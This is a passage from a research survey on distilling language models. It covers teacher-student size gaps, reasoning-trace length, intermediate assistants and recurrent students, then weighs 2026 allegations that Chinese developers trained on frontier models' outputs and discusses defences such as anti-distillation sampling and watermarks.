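| 3.8B | 4.4% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| 8.0B | 5.4% | 7.3% | 7.2% |

The 1.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens improved the student by 3.5%, even though the two models differed only in their random seeds. This is probably because even an equal teacher's probabilities are a less noisy target than the single word that comes next in the text. At 300 billion tokens, a teacher the same size as the student did slightly better than one nearly five times as large.

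Weak teachers worked only when their probabilities had a small weight in the loss. The best weight for a 0.7B teacher was often 0.2, the lowest tried, so most of the loss still came from the actual text. With an 8B student and a 1.7B teacher, perplexity improved by 3.4% on unfamiliar text but worsened by 1.9% on text like the training data.

The results on 15 question-answering benchmarks are less reliable. At 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B teacher raised accuracy by 4.3% and the 8B teacher by 2.8%, but these are relative gains on a base score of about 40%, so the two teachers differ by well under one percentage point. Two 3.8B models trained without distillation, differing only in their random seed, scored 42.9% and 42.2%, a gap of similar size. Lu and Liu also reported the best of six mixing weights for each teacher, which favours scores that are high by chance.

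### Does the capacity gap apply to teacher text?

These findings may not carry over to training on teacher text. Zhang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the gap may matter less there because a single token at each position gives the student much less to copy than a full distribution does.

Another reason to expect the gap to persist is that training on text sampled from the teacher has the same average effect as matching the teacher's probabilities on that text. A student too small to match the probabilities should therefore also struggle to learn from the samples. The problem may be smaller when the student trains on the teacher's most likely answer, which is a simpler target.

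The student is also usually pretrained already, and its developer cares more about correct answers than about loss on web text. The developer therefore can't use the formula to choose a teacher for fine-tuning. Experiments on teacher text are a better guide.

### Long traces and small students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to problems from the 7,500-question MATH training set. They compared long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size. They also compared solutions from a 72B Qwen teacher with solutions from a 3B one. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved correctly.

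The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks:

| Student | Short solutions | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
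| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |

Students with 3B parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, and students with 7B or more did better when trained on long traces. The same pattern appeared on the larger benchmarks, where chance affects scores less. The 1.5B Qwen student scored 52.3% on MATH after training on short solutions and 41.6% after training on long traces.

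The evidence that small students need small teachers is much weaker. Most of the 0.5B student's 3.5-point loss with the 72B teacher comes from a 40-question contest, on which it solved two problems instead of seven. With Gemma teachers (27B and 9B) or Llama teachers (70B and 8B), the same student scored only about 0.7 points lower with the larger teacher in each pair. The experiments do show that a small student gains little from a much larger teacher.

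Size may not be the real limit. A 1.5B Qwen model already specialised in maths had a much smaller disadvantage with long traces than the general 1.5B model. That may help explain why DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which also started from a maths model, learned so much from long traces, though DeepSeek also used about a hundred times as many examples.

Small students trained on long traces seem to learn to reconsider their answers but not when to stop. The 3B Qwen student's answers averaged about 3,400 tokens after training on long traces and 580 after training on short solutions. In one example, the student trained on long traces kept repeating itself and never finished, as Molavi and colleagues' 1.2B student often did in Swedish.

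### Shorter, mixed and rewritten traces

The simplest remedy is to train small students mostly on short solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues found that adding one long trace for every four short solutions worked better still. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion also helped.

| Student | Short only | Long only | Short and long mixed | Large and small teachers mixed |
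|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 34.7 |

The method takes little extra work, since the developer just has to run two teachers on the same problems. It gains only 2 to 2.5 points over short solutions alone. The researchers chose the proportion by comparing scores on these same benchmarks. Three extra problems on the 40-question contest account for 1.5 points of the Qwen student's gain. The student's rise on MATH, from 61.0% to 64.7%, is better evidence.

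A developer could check which traces a particular student can follow instead of sorting them by length. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 correct solutions, half of them easy for the 0.6B student and half hard for it. They gave each untrained Qwen3 student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a solution, had it finish the solution four times from each point, and counted the correct answers.

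| Student | All solutions | Easy for the 0.6B student | Hard for the 0.6B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.7B | 85.5% | 98.4% | 72.5% |
| 4B | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

A larger student helped almost only on the hard solutions. For the 0.6B student, the gap between easy and hard solutions was 66 points when it saw a quarter of the solution and 23 points when it saw three-quarters, so it mostly lacked the earlier steps. However, the test measures only whether the student reaches the right answer, not which steps it understands. Some of the larger students' advantage on the hard solutions also arises because the researchers chose solutions that the 0.6B student found difficult.

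Training a student on only the tokens of a solution would update it differently from training it on an 8B teacher's probabilities with reverse KL. The two updates disagreed more on hard solutions than on easy ones. This gap between hard and easy solutions was large for the 0.6B student (0.99 standard deviations), smaller for the 1.7B student (0.71) and slight for the 4B student (0.23). So the teacher's probabilities may be most useful to a small student on the solutions it can't finish.

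Actual training gave a similar pattern. Reverse KL raised the 0.6B student's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, by 4.3 points and the 1.7B student's by 2.6. The 4B student gained nothing and the 8B student lost a point. But these differences can't be attributed to student size alone, because each student had a different teacher, one size larger, and the two larger students updated only small adapters.

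Li, Guo and colleagues suggest rewriting the solutions a student can't finish or splitting them into smaller steps, but they did not test this. The closest test is Ishmam and Marino's work on web agents, where the teacher's corrections helped much more when they were written in the student's style. Cutting too much from traces hurts larger students, as Guha and colleagues found when they removed the reconsidered passages for a 7B student.

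### An intermediate model

A developer can also put a mid-sized model between a very large teacher and a very small student. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *BRIDGE*, used GPT-4 as the teacher, a 7B Qwen model as the assistant, and students of 350M to 560M parameters. The method has four stages:

1. The assistant rates the difficulty of the training questions, using gold labels. The software picks 10% of them, favouring questions that are difficult and unlike one another.
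2. GPT-4 answers those questions with its reasoning, and the assistant trains on the answers.
3. The student trains on 15,000 general instructions and responses, so that it can follow a prompt.
4. The assistant answers every question in the dataset, and the student trains on those answers.

These are average scores on medical, legal and financial questions, for which guessing would give about 28%:

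| Student | Untrained | Trained directly on GPT-4's text | Trained through the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 560M | 24.2 | 27.9 | 32.7 |
| OPT 350M | 23.9 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Pythia 410M | 26.9 | 26.4 | 33.1 |

The students trained through the assistant did best, but they still scored only about five points above guessing. They closed 11–16% of their gap to GPT-4, which scored 84.3. The assistant itself rose from 55.1 to 74.2, closing 65% of its gap. For questions like these, a developer who can run a 7B model should probably use the assistant instead of training a smaller student.

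The general instructions may also explain much of the students' gain. On the medical questions, students that skipped training on them averaged 27.1%, the same as students trained directly on GPT-4's text, while the full method reached 33.3%. Le and colleagues did not report results for students trained on the instructions and then directly on GPT-4's answers, so it is hard to judge how much the assistant itself contributed.

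The quality of the assistant mattered. An assistant trained on gold labels for the whole legal dataset scored 53.2%, and its students stayed at about 26%. One trained on GPT-4's reasoning for a tenth of the questions scored 65.8%, and its students reached 28–34%. Larger assistants also did better on the legal questions, and the BLOOMZ student's score rose with the size of its assistant, from 29.3% with a 3B assistant to 33.6% with a 7B one and 38.3% with a 14B one. Even a very small student can therefore benefit from a larger assistant if that assistant is more often right.

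At the prices the researchers quote, answering 10,000 questions with GPT-4 would cost about $100 to $300, and the method saves about 90% of that. But the developer has to train an extra model for about ten hours per dataset and needs gold labels to choose the questions.

An intermediate model seems unnecessary when the size gap between teacher and student is small. Zhang and colleagues inserted a 5B model between their 7B teacher and 3B student, and the student's scores fell slightly on all six benchmarks.

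### More computation from the same parameters

The last remedy is to give the student more computation without making it much larger. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to do this. A looped student passes each token through the same layers several times. A recurrent student uses the layers once per token, but feeds its final internal state for each token into the computation for the next.

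In one experiment, ordinary and recurrent 0.4B students were trained from scratch and then learned maths skills through on-policy distillation from teachers of 0.8B to 3.9B. On GSM8K, the ordinary student scored 36–37% whatever the teacher's size, while the recurrent student's score rose from 44.0% with the smallest teacher to 47.2% with the largest. On 500 MATH problems, the recurrent student's score rose from 25.8% to 34.2%, and the ordinary student's from 24.4% to 28.2%.

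During fine-tuning, they also converted a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, into a looped version that used its layers three times. Each cell gives the score on GSM8K, then on the 500 MATH problems.

| Student | No teacher | 7B teacher | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3 / 36.2 | 53.7 / 37.6 | 1× |
| Looped | 51.0 / 36.2 | 55.2 / 39.4 | 1.7× |
| Recurrent | 53.7 / 39.6 | 57.5 / 41.6 | 2.3× |

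The recurrent student had most of its lead even without a teacher. On GSM8K, it scored as high with no teacher as the ordinary student did with a 7B teacher. Adding the teacher raised its score by 3.8 points, slightly less than the ordinary student's gain of 4.4. In this experiment, extra computation improved the student, but there is little sign that it helped the student learn better from a larger teacher.

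Among the 0.4B models, the recurrent student took 1.1 times as long as the ordinary one to write each token. The looped student took 2.9 times as long and needed about three times as much memory for its record of the text so far. All the results come from single runs, and the training used the teacher's probabilities and reference solutions as well as the student's own text. Nobody has yet shown that recurrence helps a student trained on teacher text alone.

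## How much can a rival obtain by training on a frontier model's text?

In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused several Chinese developers of training their models on text from Claude, GPT and other frontier models, the most capable models available. If the accusations are accurate, this is probably the largest test so far of training on another developer's text. But the accused developers' models are large (DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 about a trillion), so the case is evidence of how much ability can be transferred through text, and much weaker evidence of how much of it a small model can absorb.

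### The allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed counts. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (each a request and its answer) to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and broken its terms of service. According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. OpenAI and Google also reported copying in February, and Lawfare, a law and security publication, reports that Google's case involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

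On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named the four companies above, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens and that distillation is the core of how they develop models. In some cases, they also identify which model's data was allegedly used to train another. For instance, they allege that Moonshot AI used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

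The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4. GPT-5, also on the list, came out in August 2025, after the stated period had ended. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained the original R1.

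Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a November 2024 paper, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers described collecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A separate team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating programming agents and trained a smaller model on them.

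Distillation is not illegal, as AsiaOne notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones.

### The replies

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the agencies' notice, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the notice as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegation baseless and a typical double standard, according to the state broadcaster CRI (2026).

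Alibaba had not answered questions from the state-run *Global Times* about Anthropic's June letter when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation to compress models. Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University also did not reply to Reuters. Chinese officials who met American officials in July defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

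These replies are about motives and about whether distillation is legitimate. No company has published a figure for how much American text it used.

### Are the volumes large enough to matter?

DeepSeek trained its own small students on about 800,000 answers, mostly long reasoning traces, and they gained a great deal on maths. That dataset is a useful yardstick for the alleged traffic with Claude:

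| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Relative to DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.2× |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 4× |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 16× |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 36× |

An exchange isn't the same as a training example, however. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI and MiniMax mostly sought skills in coding and tool use, and an agent needs many exchanges to finish one task. If each task took 30 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would come to about 430,000 recorded attempts, still far more than the 10,000 on which Raoof and colleagues trained each of their agent students.

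Some of the traffic may not have been training text. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which would provide rewards for reinforcement learning. In Hong and colleagues' rubric experiment, about 220,000 teacher calls for this kind of feedback raised a 4B student's maths score by 30 points. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the fewest in the table, are on a similar scale.

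A small number of examples can matter for plain teacher text too. Training on the thousand traces in *s1* produced a large gain, though much of it probably came from abilities the student already had. The Shanghai team had more than ten times as many examples.

The same volumes are small compared with pretraining data. If each of MiniMax's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's writing, the total would be 26 billion tokens, about 0.15% of the 17 trillion that Arcee used to train Trinity Large. Text on this scale could plausibly teach a model to work through a long coding task, but it couldn't have supplied most of the model's general knowledge.

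### How much of the rivals' progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The best argument that distillation plays a large role is that teacher text is cheap. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is paying for an expensive answer once and reusing it. At, say, $15 per million tokens, the 26 billion tokens above would cost $390,000. The agencies object that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it distilled. But by Anthropic's count, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would have cost only about $4,500 at the same price and length per exchange, excluding prompts.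 If the allegation is right, the $5.6 million mainly leaves out what American companies spent building the teacher models.

Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax valued the answers, but it doesn't show how much they improved its own model.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, goes further and describes distillation as transferring capability "with minimal performance loss". The experiments covered earlier don't support this as a general statement. Students closed anywhere from almost none to all of the gap with their teachers, depending on the task and the starting model. Students as large as these rivals' models would probably lose less than a 4B model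 does, since a 32B student can learn from long traces that overwhelm a 1.5B one.

In the experiments covered earlier, adding the teacher's probabilities to the same text helped students only modestly. A rival's lack of access to those probabilities is therefore a weak reason to think it gains little from training on the text.

Some abilities transfer poorly through text, however much a rival spends. Phi-4, for example, beat GPT-4o on competition maths but recalled far fewer facts. A rival model that does well on a wide range of tasks must have got much of that breadth from its own pretraining, which takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips.

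Kimi K3 looks like the closest thing to a direct test. The agencies allege that Moonshot AI trained it on a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's text, and DW, the German broadcaster, reports that it rivals Fable 5 on key benchmarks. But Moonshot AI might have reached that result by building a strong model and using Claude's text only for final refinements, or the text might have supplied most of K3's skill at coding and reasoning.

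Outsiders can't tell these apart because the training mix is secret. They don't know how many of the exchanges survived filtering, how much weight those exchanges had in training, or what the model could do beforehand. We would need the model's base score to calculate how much of the gap it closed, and a second model trained without the American text to isolate that text's effect. The agencies don't provide either. They infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the traffic, which is evidence of effort rather than of how much the model learned. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in a high estimate, while Chinese officials and companies have an interest in a low one.

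Future events may provide better evidence. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as providers get better at detecting distillation. If providers cut off most of the distillation traffic and rivals' progress slowed, that would support his view, but the cause would be hard to isolate because Washington is tightening chip restrictions at the same time.

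### Detecting the copying and making text less useful

Withholding the reasoning trace is probably the most effective defence available, since Guha and colleagues' student models lost about half their score when the traces were cut short. Some providers already hide their models' full reasoning, but this means customers can't check how a model reached its answer.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies subtly change their responses to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. Even an accurate detector could raise many false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 accounts belongs to a distiller, and the detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of honest accounts. Among a million accounts, it would flag 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 91% of the accounts getting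 altered answers would belong to honest customers.

Altering the answers might not hurt the rival much. Yu and colleagues' student models kept nearly all of their improvement when they trained only on wrong solutions. Those errors arose naturally, and errors designed to mislead a student could do more damage. Savani and colleagues tried something similar in 2025 by steering the teacher towards tokens that raise a student's loss on later tasks. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) surveys such defences and notes that methods like this can also lower the quality of honest users' answers.

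Their own method tries to avoid that drawback by leaving the model unchanged and controlling the random numbers used to pick tokens. The provider derives these numbers from the meaning of a question and how many times the account has asked something similar. A customer with one account gets fresh random numbers each time, so the answers follow the model's usual probabilities. Two accounts that ask similar questions the same number of times share random numbers, so a rival that pools text from many accounts collects related answers instead of independent ones.

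Diao and colleagues bound the gap between the student's training loss and its loss on new text. If a rival has $K$ accounts that each send $T$ requests, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$ with ordinary sampling, but only to $1/\sqrt{T}$ with the simplest version of their method, which ignores the content of the questions. Extra accounts don't reduce the bound in that version, so with 100 accounts it is ten times larger than with ordinary sampling.

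In experiments with a 397B Qwen teacher and students of 7B and 8B, the method lowered the students' scores on maths and programming. The protection depends on the range of questions in the task, and Diao and colleagues designed it for rivals who want one narrow skill. It may also do little where a small dataset is enough. In *s1*, training on 59 times as many examples added little, so a rival in a similar case could lose most of its independent examples and still get most of the gain. The method can also disadvantage some honest users, since a research team that pooled answers from several accounts would unknowingly get related samples.

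Watermarks have a different purpose, which is to prove copying after the fact. A typical text watermark uses a secret key to make the model slightly favour certain tokens. According to Diao and colleagues, Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that traces of this preference persist in a student, even when only a small part of its training text carried the watermark. With enough text to test, even a slight trace can be detected. Suppose the favoured tokens make up 50% of ordinary writing but 52% of a student's. Over 10,000 tokens, treated as independent, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the excess is four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. However, most watermarks change the model's output somewhat for everyone, and they don't stop the student from learning.

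Rawat and colleagues' method for identifying a student model's teacher doesn't need a watermark, but it requires the student's probabilities from before and after training, and a suspected company may not release both versions. Either this method or a watermark test could show that a model had trained on Claude's text, but neither would measure how much the model improved as a result.
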